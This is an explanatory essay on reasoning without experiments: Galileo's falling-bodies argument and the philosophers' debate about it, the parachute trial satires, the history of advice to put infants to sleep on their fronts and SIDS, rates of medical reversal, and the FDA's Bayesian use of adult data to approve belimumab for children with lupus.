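Electric charge provides a good test, because physicists know the right answer. Suppose two bodies of equal mass, with charges of 1 and 3, are in a uniform electric field, and nothing else pushes or pulls them. The force on each is proportional to its charge, and acceleration is force divided by mass, so in suitable units they accelerate at 1 and 3. If a light rod now joins them, the pair has a charge of 4 and twice the mass of either body, so it accelerates at 2. The slower body has held back the faster one, as in Galileo's step 3, and the pair accelerates less than the body with charge 3 even though it has more charge.

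Galileo's reasoning correctly rules out a law in which charge alone determines acceleration. Under such a law, the pair would have to accelerate at 4, which conflicts with the intermediate value. But it would be wrong to conclude that all charged bodies accelerate alike, because more charge does produce more acceleration in bodies of equal mass. The contradiction arises only if one forgets that joining the bodies adds their masses as well as their charges.

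When two bodies with charges q₁ and q₂ and masses m₁ and m₂ are tied together, their acceleration is proportional to (q₁ + q₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which always lies between q₁/m₁ and q₂/m₂. The same holds for gravity if weight takes the place of charge, because a body's acceleration in a vacuum depends on its weight divided by its mass, where mass means resistance to being accelerated. If platinum had one per cent more weight for its mass than titanium, it would fall slightly faster, and a platinum ball tied to a titanium one would fall at an intermediate rate. Galileo's argument excludes a law on which speed rises with total weight alone, but it does not exclude this case, so it cannot show that the ratio of weight to mass is the same for every material.

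### Where measurement was needed

In air, heavier bodies often do fall faster. A falling ball stops accelerating when the drag of the air equals its weight. At ordinary speeds the drag on a ball is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. If two balls are the same size and one weighs four times as much, the heavier one stops accelerating only when its drag is four times as great, which happens at twice the speed.

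In a thick liquid such as honey, Aristotle's rule can be correct. Drag there is proportional to speed, so balls of equal size sink at final speeds proportional to their weight minus the weight of the honey they displace. Two such balls could sink at speeds of eight and four, like Galileo's stones. Joined by a long thread, they would have a combined weight of 12 and twice the drag of one ball, so they would sink at six. Step 4 of the argument is true of these balls, but step 6 is false because their speed depends on drag as well as weight.

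Even balls of the same material can pose a problem for the argument. El Skaf reports a point by David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg about two lead balls of different sizes. Tied side by side, the balls reach a final speed between their separate ones, but a single ball melted from both falls faster than either because it has less surface for its weight. For balls weighing 1 and 8 units, the usual formula for drag in air gives relative final speeds of 1 and 1.41 separately, about 1.34 when tied and about 1.44 when melted together. Joining two bodies therefore leads to an intermediate speed only if the drag on each part stays about the same.

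Galileo used observation to extend his conclusion from bodies of one material to all bodies. Gold sinks in mercury and lead floats, but in air, he wrote, a gold ball falling 100 cubits would beat a copper one by less than four finger-breadths. Since the differences in speed shrank as the medium got thinner, he thought it "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum. El Skaf notes that this did not rule out the density law of 1590, under which the differences would also shrink but never reach zero. Galileo therefore added that a lead ball pulls further and further ahead of a bladder as they fall. Their densities stay the same, so he attributed the growing gap to the air, whose resistance increases with speed. He also described experiments with pendulums whose bobs were made of different materials, which let him repeat a short fall many times.

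General relativity depends on the claim that all bodies fall alike in a vacuum, which physicists now call the weak equivalence principle. The most precise test so far used the MICROSCOPE satellite, which compared the free fall of a titanium-alloy mass and a platinum-alloy mass in orbit from 2016 to 2018. *MICROSCOPE mission* (2022) gives the final Eötvös ratio, the difference between the two accelerations divided by their average, as −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The statistical uncertainty is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the systematic uncertainty is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the result is consistent with zero. If the accelerations of two balls dropped 100 metres in a vacuum differed by three parts in 10¹⁵, the second ball would be less than a hundredth of an atom's width above the ground when the first landed.

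The satellite also carried two platinum masses. Any difference in how those two fell would have pointed to a fault in the instrument, and *Result of the MICROSCOPE Weak Equivalence Principle test* (2022) reports none, to within about one part in 10¹⁵. The test of titanium against platinum improved on the best earlier one by a factor of nearly a hundred. A clear difference between the two metals would have forced physicists to revise general relativity, but it would not have made the idea of tying titanium to platinum contradictory, so the question had to be settled by measurement.

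### What philosophers make of the argument

Philosophers disagree about how thought experiments, which work out what would happen in an imagined situation, can teach anyone about nature. Galileo's stones are their favourite example, and James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, calls it the most beautiful thought experiment ever devised. Brown thinks that a few thought experiments provide a priori knowledge of nature. On his account, once the contradiction has refuted Aristotle, the correct law, that heavy bodies, light bodies and tied pairs all fall at the same speed, is "perfectly obvious", and nobody collected new data to reach it. He says the law is not a truth of logic either, since red things might have fallen faster than blue ones. Galileo's contradiction would not arise in that case, because tying two red things together does not make anything redder.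 He suggests that laws of nature are abstract objects, as some philosophers believe numbers are, and that the mind can sometimes perceive them, though it can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

Colour is a problem for Brown. If Galileo's argument cannot exclude a law based on colour, then anyone who finds it obvious that all bodies fall alike must already have dismissed colour, most likely because they have never seen it make a difference. Brown also claims that Galileo's reasoning defeats any similar law based on a quantity that adds up when bodies are joined, as height and volume can. Charge adds up too, and the charge test shows that the claim holds only for laws in which that quantity alone determines the rate of fall. Brown invites readers to try the argument on the proposed "fifth force", which would make bodies of different chemical composition fall at slightly different rates. The argument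 would not refute such a force, for the reasons given above.

John Norton, Brown's main opponent since 1986, thinks that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. He argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that reasoning can only transform what people already know, so any knowledge of nature in the conclusion must already be in the premises, stated or not. In his 1996 paper, he rewrote Galileo's thought experiment as a numbered argument and found that the final step, which concludes that all bodies fall at the same speed, needs the hidden assumption about weight. Without that assumption, he wrote, the step looks "more like a clumsy fudge or a stumble" than a glimpse of a law.

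Norton supports his view with pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite results. In one, a helicopter rotor doubles in radius while turning half as fast. It now moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. After endless doublings the rotor is infinitely large and no longer turns, yet it still provides lift. In the other, a rotor that does not turn provides no lift, no matter how many times its size is doubled. If these are arguments, at least one of them contains a false premise or a bad step that people can look for. A likely error is the assumption that what holds at every stage of the doubling also holds at the end, since the rotor turns at every stage but not at the end. Someone who thinks that the mind perceives laws directly has to explain what went wrong with the perception, and Brown offers no comparable method for finding out.

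Brown's best reply is that being able to rewrite something as an argument does not show that it was one. People judge who is bigger by looking, and showing that the bigger person always has more molecules would not prove that they judge by counting molecules. He also discusses a picture that proves that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n²/2 + n/2. Rows of one square, two squares and so on form a staircase, which is half of a large square plus n half-squares along the diagonal. About half of the mathematicians he shows it to say they can see the standard proof in it, and half say they cannot. This is a fair point about how people become convinced, but it doesn't help much with falling bodies, because a picture of squares does not have to match how platinum behaves. Norton answers that if thought experiments were a separate route to knowledge, it would be a strange coincidence that they never establish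 more than arguments can. Brown accepts that the burden of proof is on him.

Norton's account explains less about where the premises come from. Palmieri reports that Galileo wrote in the 1630s that reason, not experience, had first persuaded him that bodies of the same density fall alike. Norton can reply that experience Galileo had stopped noticing may have persuaded him, and the wood and the bladder in the 1590 manuscript suggest this.

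In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), Tamar Szabó Gendler tries to explain how such unnoticed knowledge comes into use. She holds that reasoning about particular imagined objects can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same initial information would not. The dumbbell shows how this might work. On paper, an Aristotelian can say that the tied stones are one body or two, whichever is convenient. Someone who pictures the rod thinning to a hair finds that they don't believe this, and so discovers something they already knew about motion but had never put into words. Camilleri (2014), in *Toward a constructivist epistemology of thought experiments in science*, develops this into a process of self-questioning in which a logical argument gradually takes shape. Norton could accept all of this and say that the newly noticed belief is another premise.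 Gendler would answer that nobody had that premise available until they imagined the case. By this point they agree that the knowledge came from earlier experience, but differ over whether drawing it out is a form of argument. Gendler also claims less for Galileo than Brown does. As El Skaf quotes her, she thinks he showed only that natural speed does not depend on weight.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg are the most sceptical about what Galileo achieved. Their paper *On poor and not so poor thought experiments* (2007) calls his argument "one of the best" as a refutation of Aristotle but seriously flawed as a proof that all bodies fall alike, because it tacitly assumes that only weight matters. They conclude that real experiments are the best way to develop a theory of falling. A real experiment can also refute Aristotle. On his theory, if a heavy lead ball takes five seconds to fall from a tower,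 one a tenth of its weight should take fifty, a difference too large for a breeze to hide. The engineer Simon Stevin, whose test they date to 1605, dropped two such balls 30 feet onto a plank and heard them land with a single sound.

*Two New Sciences* suggests what the argument can add to a test like Stevin's. Salviati admits that a large ball lands about two finger-breadths ahead of a small one. Taken alone, that measurement supports a weaker form of Aristotle's view, that heavier bodies fall very slightly faster. The argument about the two stones counts equally against this version, because the contradiction arises however small the difference in speed. Galileo therefore had a reason to look for another cause, and he found one in the air, which slows small bodies more because they have more surface for their weight.

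## Parachutes, infants' sleep and medical advice without trials

In medicine, people who ask for data usually want a randomised trial, because weaker comparisons have badly misled doctors. Women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease than women who did not, and researchers treated this as a reason to recommend the therapy. When trials assigned women to it at random, it increased their risk of heart disease. The lower rate in the earlier studies came from some other difference between the two groups of women.

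Smith and Pell (2003) give this example themselves in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, although most readers remember the paper as a joke about demanding trials for everything. Doctors give some advice that no trial has tested. Some of it is as good as "wear a parachute", but other untested advice, such as putting babies to sleep on their fronts, has led to thousands of deaths.

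### Two jokes about parachutes

Smith, a professor of obstetrics, and Pell, a public health consultant, were mocking critics who dismiss a treatment merely because no randomised trial has tested it. They wrote their joke as a systematic review, which collects every study of a question by a fixed procedure. They searched the medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They pointed out that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without a parachute, and that others have died using one. They also suggested that people who jump without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than people who wear one, so parachutes may only appear to save lives. They concluded that either doctors should accept that common sense is sometimes enough, or the strictest advocates of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a placebo-controlled crossover trial,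 jumping once with a parachute and once without.

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh et al., 2018) reports a randomised trial. The researchers approached 92 aircraft passengers, and 23 agreed to jump from a parked plane or helicopter. They were randomly assigned to wear either a parachute or an empty backpack. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachutes had no measurable benefit. The volunteers fell 0.6 metres on average, whereas the passengers who did not take part were about nine kilometres up.

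The joke this time was aimed at people who read a trial's conclusion without asking who took part. Nobody gets badly hurt falling 0.6 metres, with or without a working parachute, so by Bayes' rule the result should not change anyone's odds that parachutes work. Doctors sometimes complain in earnest that a trial studied the wrong people. Trials of stents (small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open) in the arteries of the kidney found no benefit, and defenders of the procedure say that doctors had kept out of the trials the patients who most needed a stent. Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, reply that no randomised trial has shown stents to improve outcomes in any group of patients with narrowed kidney arteries. Leaving out the patients who most needed a stent could make a trial miss a benefit, but that is not a reason to think the benefit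 exists.

### What people already know about falling

There was no trial of parachutes, but there was plenty of evidence for them in the broad sense. People have always known that falls from great heights kill almost everyone, and survivors are rare enough to be listed in record books. *Recreational Skydiving*, a review covering some 62 million parachute jumps, gives a death rate of 0.0011%, or about one in 90,000. Even if one person in ten survived a long fall without a parachute, which is far more than actually do, going without would be about 80,000 times as deadly.

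The mechanics were also well known. A person falling flat reaches about 50 metres per second before drag balances their weight. An open canopy increases the effective area roughly a hundredfold. Because drag grows with the square of speed, this cuts the falling speed to a tenth, about 5 metres per second. A person lands at that speed after jumping off a wall 1.3 metres high, but would have to fall nearly 130 metres in a vacuum to land at 50 metres per second. An engineer who had never seen a parachute could work this out from measurements of drag on other objects.

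The usual worries about observational data hardly matter when an effect is this large. Chance cannot produce it. The psychiatric illness that Smith and Pell proposed cannot either, because whatever else distinguished people without parachutes would have to make them tens of thousands of times more likely to die on landing. The apparent benefit of the hormones, by contrast, could arise if the women who took them were only somewhat healthier to begin with. A trial could still be useful for choosing between two similar parachutes, since a small difference in injuries could easily come from differences in who uses them.

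### Bismuth and wax

John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) offers a theory of how background knowledge supports conclusions like this. It compares two inferences. The first is that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do. The second is that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists rely on the one about bismuth and would not accept the one about wax.

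Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, so a few of them can represent the rest, but "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. Norton calls a fact that licenses such an inference a material postulate. It serves as a warrant, even if the person making the inference is unaware of it. It also limits how far the inference can go. Norton says that elements are only "generally" uniform because some, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

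In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton concludes that no general rule separates good inductions from bad ones. An induction is an inference that goes beyond what its premises guarantee. "Some A's are B's, so all A's are B's" is nearly always a poor argument, and adding "provided that the A's are uniform" helps only if one knows in which respects they are uniform. The number of cases matters less than one might expect. Marie Curie obtained only a few tenths of a gram of radium from several tons of uranium ore residue, but she reported the shape of radium chloride crystals as a fact about the substance in general, and Ernest Rutherford soon repeated it in his own survey. She could generalize from so little because crystallographers already knew that each salt has a characteristic family of crystal shapes.

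On this account, parachutes resemble bismuth and need no trial, because the air slows every canopy in the same way and the jumper's age, habits or state of mind make almost no difference. Norton gives the example of a lamp that works again after somebody changes the bulb. The old bulb was the problem, because changing a bulb very rarely cures any other fault. Some medical treatments are like this too. In *Of parachutes, nasal peas, and RCTs*, Glasziou describes a colleague with Parkinson's disease whose slow, shaky movements became almost normal with deep brain stimulation. He thinks such a treatment needs no randomised trial, because one can turn the stimulator off and see the difference.

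Randomised trials rely on background facts as well. Researchers can attribute a result to the treatment only because patients were assigned at random, and they need a further fact to apply that result to other patients. Yeh's trial found no benefit from parachutes, but its volunteers jumped from parked aircraft, so the result doesn't apply to people jumping from aircraft in flight.

An obvious difficulty for the theory is that people have to learn the background facts too. Norton accepts in *Material Induction* that an empiricist will look to experience to support these facts, which requires further inductions, each licensed by facts of its own. He argues that this does not bring back Hume's problem of how anyone can justify reasoning from past to future. Even if he is wrong, critics can use the theory to question any untested advice by asking which fact makes the known cases a guide to the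 new one and how anyone knows that fact.

### How many treatments are like parachutes

Doctors often cite Smith and Pell to argue that a treatment is too obviously good to test. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who studies medical evidence, has helped to check these claims twice. The first check covered 822 articles that cited their satirical paper, of which 35 compared a particular practice to a parachute. Researchers had finished, started or abandoned randomised trials of 22 of these practices. Sixteen had trial results, which supported the practice in six cases, went against it in five and were mixed in five.

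Xu and Prasad extended the count to September 2020 and found 21 more comparisons. Fourteen of these practices had been tested in trials, which supported five, refuted seven and gave mixed results for two. Across both counts, trials clearly supported 11 of 30 practices, though the cases are not all separate because kidney stents appear in both. Where there was a benefit, it was much smaller than that of a parachute, which saves nearly everyone who uses one. The largest benefit in the later count came from a drug that raised the number of platelets, which help blood clot, in 47% of patients, compared with 3% on a placebo, a difference of 44 patients in every hundred.

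Some of the refutations are less convincing than they look. One article likened scanning critically ill patients to using a parachute. Xu and Prasad count this as refuted by a trial in which some injured patients had an immediate whole-body scan and the rest had conventional imaging, plus further scans if their doctors thought them necessary. Every patient in that trial had some kind of imaging, so it could not show that imaging is useless. Another article recommended giving bleeding patients large amounts of plasma and platelets early, and one of the two trials Xu and Prasad cite against it compared two kinds of salt solution.

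The count also leaves out the practices most likely to deserve the comparison with parachutes, such as clearing a blocked airway in an emergency or operating on a patient who is bleeding between the skull and the brain. No trial had tested these, because few doctors would agree to withhold them. The figure of 11 in 30 is therefore a poor estimate of how often doctors are right about untested treatments in general, but it is a good reason to distrust the parachute comparison when somebody uses it to argue against a trial that other doctors are willing to run.

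Even a result that looks spectacular can leave questions unanswered. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug given to patients with one genetic type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients, the tumour disappeared on every standard test, and none had needed surgery. Even if half of such patients would have done as well without the drug, twelve successes in a row would happen by luck only about once in 4,000 attempts, so luck is not a serious explanation. But tumours that disappear can return, and the patients must be followed for longer to find out how many of these do.

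### Laying babies on their fronts

In the 1940s, pathologists in the United States and Britain were trying to explain why apparently healthy babies died in their sleep. Doctors now call such a death sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) if investigation finds no cause. This history comes from *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005), which reviewed the medical studies and 83 books and pamphlets for parents.

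In 1944 Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. The state began to warn parents. A year later a paediatrician named Woolley rejected the idea, partly because it made parents feel guilty and partly because of an experiment. He had covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. The babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. The warnings soon stopped, although Woolley's measurements showed only that the babies he watched could get air through blankets, and not whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often than others.

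The 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, a handbook by the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, recommended that babies sleep on their backs. The 1956 edition recommended sleeping on the front. In the 1958 edition, Spock explained why he advised against the back: "If he vomits, he's more likely to choke on the vomitus." He added that a baby on its back tends to keep its head turned to the same side, which may flatten the head. Other writers repeated these arguments, and some books recommended sleeping on the front until 1988. A few authors objected to the position, including one who warned in 1953 that babies could suffocate and another who called it an American fashion in 1966.

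*Maternal knowledge and practice of safe infant sleep position in South Ethiopia* gives the current medical view that lying flat on the back does not increase babies' risk of choking, even if they have reflux. A healthy sleeping baby can swallow and cough, and when it lies on its back its windpipe is above its gullet, so milk that comes up would have to flow upward to enter the windpipe. Spock's argument sounds sensible because an unconscious adult lying face up can choke on vomit, which is why first-aiders turn such people on their side. Spock was right about the flattened head. Gilbert and colleagues report that babies who sleep on their fronts have rounder heads, at least in the short term.

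### What two studies had shown by 1970

Gilbert and colleagues found 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of living babies from the same community. None was a randomised trial, and nearly all were case-control studies, which compare the past behaviour of people with and without some outcome. The reviewers pooled the first two, from London and Northern Ireland, which were available by 1970. The odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs, which means almost three times the risk because SIDS is rare. The 95% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance variation, ran from 1.15 to 7.47.

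If the logarithm of the odds ratio is treated as normally distributed, a standard approximation, the pooled result was about twelve times as likely if front sleeping tripled the odds as if it made no difference. A doctor who had put the chance that front sleeping was dangerous at one in five should then have raised it to about three in four. This calculation ignores bias in the studies, which there was reason to worry about. The researcher behind the Northern Irish study doubted his own finding because it was statistically significant for the position in which a baby usually slept but not for the position in which it died. Comparing the front with all other positions combined, rather than with the back, would not have given a significant result until 1986. Gilbert and colleagues concede that doctors in 1970 might have judged the evidence too weak to change their advice, but think it should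 at least have led to more studies.

Nobody had pooled the evidence, however. The two studies treated sleeping position as one factor among several, and neither author directly compared sleeping on the front with sleeping on the back. One American researcher reported that 85% of the SIDS victims in a large study had been on their fronts and said that other babies slept that way too, but gave no figures for them. Nobody published another comparison between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers collected the data then. The first overview of the studies came in 1988.

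The advice also made the danger harder to see. Families who follow health advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons. Suppose that front sleeping multiplies the risk by 4.5, and that families who follow advice have two thirds the risk of other families, whatever position their babies sleep in. While doctors recommend the front, the babies on their fronts belong mostly to the safer families, so their risk appears to be 4.5 × 2/3, or 3 times that of babies on their backs. Once doctors recommend the back, the safer families switch, and the ratio appears to be 4.5 ÷ 2/3, or 6.75. These made-up figures come close to the pooled odds ratios that Gilbert and colleagues found, 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. (Bereaved parents may also have been reluctant to report a position that doctors had told them to avoid.) If front sleeping had multiplied the risk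 by only 1.5, the same difference between families would have hidden the harm completely while doctors recommended the front. Smith and Pell were joking when they raised the question of what kind of person wears a parachute, but the same question mattered here because the effect of front sleeping was large but not enormous.

In the early 1990s health authorities in several countries began campaigns for babies to sleep on their backs. Deaths from SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries as fewer babies slept on their fronts, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the strongest evidence. To estimate how many deaths the old advice caused, they assumed that the death rate in England and Wales could always have been 0.6 per thousand births, as it was the year after the campaign. On that assumption there were 11,000 extra deaths there between 1974 and 1991, nearly twelve a week, and at least 50,000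 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the British calculation crude. It counts the whole difference as an effect of the advice, and a review in 1970 would have saved that many babies only if doctors had believed it and parents had acted on it quickly.

No randomised trial has tested whether the advice to put babies to sleep on their backs prevents SIDS either. *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* notes that a trial of different positions would now raise safety concerns. Of the 54 studies that Priyadarshi, Balachander and Sankar (2022) reviewed in *Effect of sleep position in term healthy newborns*, 43 were observational. Doctors are confident in the advice because studies with different methods agree and because deaths fell in one country after another once parents followed it.

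### How often trials overturn established practice

Front sleeping could be an unusual case, so it helps to know how often accepted treatments fail when tested. In 2013 Prasad and colleagues published a review of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than what it had replaced or than doing less. The researchers called these results medical reversals.

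Herrera-Perez, Haslam, Prasad and colleagues (2019) made a larger count in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. Of the 3,017 trials they examined, 1,644 tested established practices, and 396 of those (24%) were reversals. One reversal concerned tight stockings meant to prevent blood clots in the legs of patients who had just had a stroke. Clots formed in 10% of the patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while 5% of the wearers had harmful side effects, compared with 1% of the others. Systematic reviews confirmed that the practice did not work for 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share to 13%.

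Such figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* reports shares from 16% to 46% across seven earlier searches of the literature. The lowest figure came from a different kind of count, of highly cited studies that claimed a treatment worked but were contradicted by later research.

None of these shares is the probability that a randomly chosen medical practice is useless. Trials are expensive, and researchers have most reason to test a practice that some of them already doubt. Leading journals may also prefer trials that overturn a common practice to trials that confirm it. Both tendencies would make reversals look too common, and so would leaving out treatments that work so plainly that nobody tests them. But practices that nobody thought to question are also missing, and for many years front sleeping was one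 of them. For an ordinary treatment that doctors accept and some researchers doubt, it seems reasonable to start with a probability between one in eight and two in five that it is no better than the alternative. That probability is too high for long use to settle the matter, though most such practices do not get overturned.

### Telling the two apart in 1958

Even without the later studies, someone in 1958 could have seen that the case for front sleeping was much weaker than the case for parachutes. Spock's stated reason concerned only choking, while parents needed to know which position was safest overall. Even if babies choked more often on their backs, they might have died more often of something else on their fronts. Abramson had already named suffocation in print as a possible cause. With one plausible danger on each side, reasoning alone could not show which was greater. Parachutes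 have drawbacks too, such as tangled lines and broken ankles, but no study was needed to show that hitting the ground at 50 metres per second is worse.

Spock also had no background fact that supported his inference as well as the mechanics of drag supports the use of parachutes. Choking in unconscious adults is a guide to choking in sleeping babies only if both groups swallow and cough alike, and he offered no evidence that they do. Nobody knew why babies died suddenly in their sleep, and the deaths may have had several causes, so what was true of some might not be true of others, as with samples of wax but not of bismuth.

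Parents and doctors could not correct the mistake from their own experience either. When a parachute fails, everyone present knows within a minute or so. But suppose a doctor looks after 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs, with a death rate of 0.6 per thousand, and 1,000 who sleep on their fronts, with three times that risk. The doctor should expect about two deaths in all, and there is roughly a one in three chance that the front sleepers will have no more deaths than the back sleepers. Parents could, however, see every night that babies slept longer on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues think this probably happened because the position makes babies harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing and heartbeat, so the longer sleep may have been part of the danger.

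This would have shown a reader in 1958 that Spock's reason was too weak to justify changing how millions of babies slept, and that somebody needed to compare babies who had died with babies who had not. It would not have shown that front sleeping was deadly. The London researchers who first recorded how both groups slept began collecting their cases that same year and published them in 1965.

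## A lupus drug for children and the use of adult data

Spock's warning about choking probably drew on experience with unconscious adults, but nobody worked out how much that experience should count for sleeping babies. An analyst can do this with Bayesian statistics, by counting past experience as a number of patients and lowering that number if those patients differed from the new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, used such a calculation in 2019 to help judge a lupus drug for children, because the only trial in children had just 93 patients.

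### Past patients as a prior

Suppose a doctor has given a treatment to 100 patients and it worked for 30 of them. A new trial then reports 12 successes in 20 patients. If the doctor's patients were just like those in the trial, the doctor would naturally combine the two groups, which gives 42 successes in 120 patients, or 35%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if a Beta distribution represents the doctor's experience. Beta(a, b) is a curve over all possible success rates p. Its height is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a + b). The probability of seeing s successes and f failures is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. Multiplying the curve by this probability adds the exponents, so the trial turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + s, b + f). The numbers a and b therefore act as counts of past successes and failures. The doctor starts from Beta(30, 70), and the trial turns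 it into Beta(42, 78), which has an average of 35%.

Someone with no experience of the treatment might start from Beta(1, 1), a flat prior in which every success rate is equally likely. The trial turns this into Beta(13, 9), which has an average of 59%. That is slightly below the 60% observed in the trial because even the flat prior counts as one imagined success and one imagined failure.

The doctor may also suspect that the earlier patients are only a rough guide, perhaps because they were older. If the doctor counts each of them as a tenth of a patient, the prior is Beta(3, 7), and the estimate after the trial is 15 in 30, or 50%.

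The effective sample size of a prior is the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior. For Beta(a, b), it is a + b. Statisticians have proposed several ways to calculate it for more complicated priors.

| Prior | Effective sample size | Estimate after 12 successes in 20 | Probability that the treatment works more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(30, 70), past patients in full | 100 | 35% | About 1 in 2,000 |
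| Beta(3, 7), past patients at a tenth | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Beta(1, 1), no past patients | 2 | 59% | 81% |

If two doctors read the same trial and differ only in how many past patients they count, one could be almost certain that the treatment usually fails and the other fairly confident that it usually works.

### The belimumab trials

In lupus, the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The drug belimumab blocks a protein that helps some of the responsible immune cells survive. After two large trials, the FDA approved belimumab as an infusion for adults in 2011 and required its maker to study it in children.

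*Safety and efficacy of intravenous belimumab in children with systemic lupus erythematosus* (Brunner, Abud-Mendoza and colleagues, 2020) reports the children's trial. Twenty-nine hospitals and clinics in ten countries took more than four years to recruit 93 patients aged 5 to 17. Investigators randomly assigned 53 to belimumab and 40 to a placebo, and all continued their usual treatment. A child counted as a responder if, after a year, their disease activity score had fallen by at least four points without a marked worsening in the doctor's overall rating or in particular organs. The adult trials used the same measure, and the FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for companies that develop drugs for rare diseases, gives their results.

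| Trial | Responders on placebo | Responders on belimumab | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 17 of 39 (43.6%) | 28 of 53 (52.8%) | 1.49 (0.64 to 3.46) |
| Adults, study 1056 | 93 of 275 (34%) | 118 of 273 (43%) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Adults, study 1057 | 125 of 287 (44%) | 167 of 290 (58%) | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.6) |

The estimated benefit was about as large in children as in adults, but the trial had so few children that this could easily have been luck. With a flat prior and a normal approximation for the log odds ratio, the children's trial alone gives a probability of about 82% that the drug helps at all. The usual standard for a single trial corresponds to 97.5%. A trial would need more than 500 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the adults'. Recruiting them would take over twenty years at the pace of this trial.

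Some of the other outcomes looked better. Severe flares occurred in 17% of the children on belimumab and 35% of those on placebo, and the belimumab group also did better on response criteria designed for children. But the share whose response lasted over the final two months was almost the same in both groups, at 43% and 41%. Brunner and colleagues had planned no formal tests, and a trial that measures many outcomes will usually show a few encouraging differences by chance.

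### Mixing an adult prior with a sceptical one

Giving each adult's data the same weight as each child's would have made the children's trial pointless. The two adult trials had 1,125 patients on placebo or on the dose that the children received, twelve times as many as the children's trial. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which contains draft recommendations for companies, warns that adult results used in this way would typically meet the standard on their own and often overwhelm the results of a trial in children.

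Analysts can instead count each adult as a fixed fraction of a child, as the doctor did with Beta(3, 7), but that fraction stays the same whether or not the children turn out to resemble the adults. In *Application of Bayesian Statistics to Support Approval of Intravenous Belimumab in Children* (2019), Pottackal, Travis and colleagues describe how they and other FDA staff used a mixture of two priors, in which the amount of discounting depends on the new results.

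The doctor could do this too, by giving equal weight to Beta(30, 70), in case the old patients are a good guide, and Beta(1, 1), in case they are no guide. The probability of exactly 12 successes in 20 is 0.7% under the first prior and 4.8% under the flat one. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the old patients falls from 50% to 12%, and the estimated success rate is 56%. With 6 successes in 20, which matches the doctor's 30%, the weight would have risen to 79%.

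The prior in the belimumab analysis combined two parts. One was the effect measured in the two adult trials. The other was sceptical, equivalent to data from a very small number of patients in whom the drug made no difference. The weight on the adult part represented how strongly one believed that the drug worked similarly in children and adults. The FDA considered weights from 0 to 100%, and at 55% or more, the probability that belimumab helps children was at least 97.5%.

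The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the children's results raised the weight on the adult part. Under the adult part, the drug almost certainly helps. Under the sceptical part, which contains very little information, the probability that it helps stays close to 82%. An overall probability of 97.5% therefore requires a weight of about 86% on the adult part after the trial. To raise the weight from 55% to 86%, the children's results must have been about five times as likely under the adult part as under the sceptical part.

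| Odds ratio in the children | Probability that the drug helps, from the children alone | With the adult data in full | With a 55% weight on the adult data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49, the actual result | 82% | Over 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 1, no difference | 50% | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 0.67, the result reversed | 18% | Over 99.9% | 57% |

A disappointing trial in children would have kept the probability below the standard with the mixture, but not with the full adult data. Still, 89% is high for a drug that had just done no better than placebo.

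The sceptical part was less sceptical than its name suggests. It represented so few patients that it allowed for very large benefits and harms, which left a fairly low probability for the modest benefit that the trial found. This accounts for most of the factor of five. A person who doubts that belimumab works in children would more likely expect an effect close to zero. If the sceptical part had put 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.68 and 1.48, the same rough calculation with a 55% weight on the adult data would have given a probability of only about 88%, and reaching 97.5% would have taken a weight of about 90%.

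The FDA's reviewers considered a weight of at least 55% reasonable. The agency also took into account the drug levels in the children's blood, the other outcomes and the lack of alternatives. In April 2019 it approved the infusion for children aged 5 to 17, the first treatment it had approved specifically for children with lupus.

### Telling experience from invention

The belimumab analysis supports the idea that past experience can serve as data, since the adult results count as additional patients in a question about children. But the same arithmetic works on a made-up prior. A person who has never treated anyone can write down Beta(30, 70), which has an effective sample size of 100 and leads to an estimate of 35%, just as the doctor's prior does. To find out whether a prior came from experience, one has to look at how the person arrived at it.

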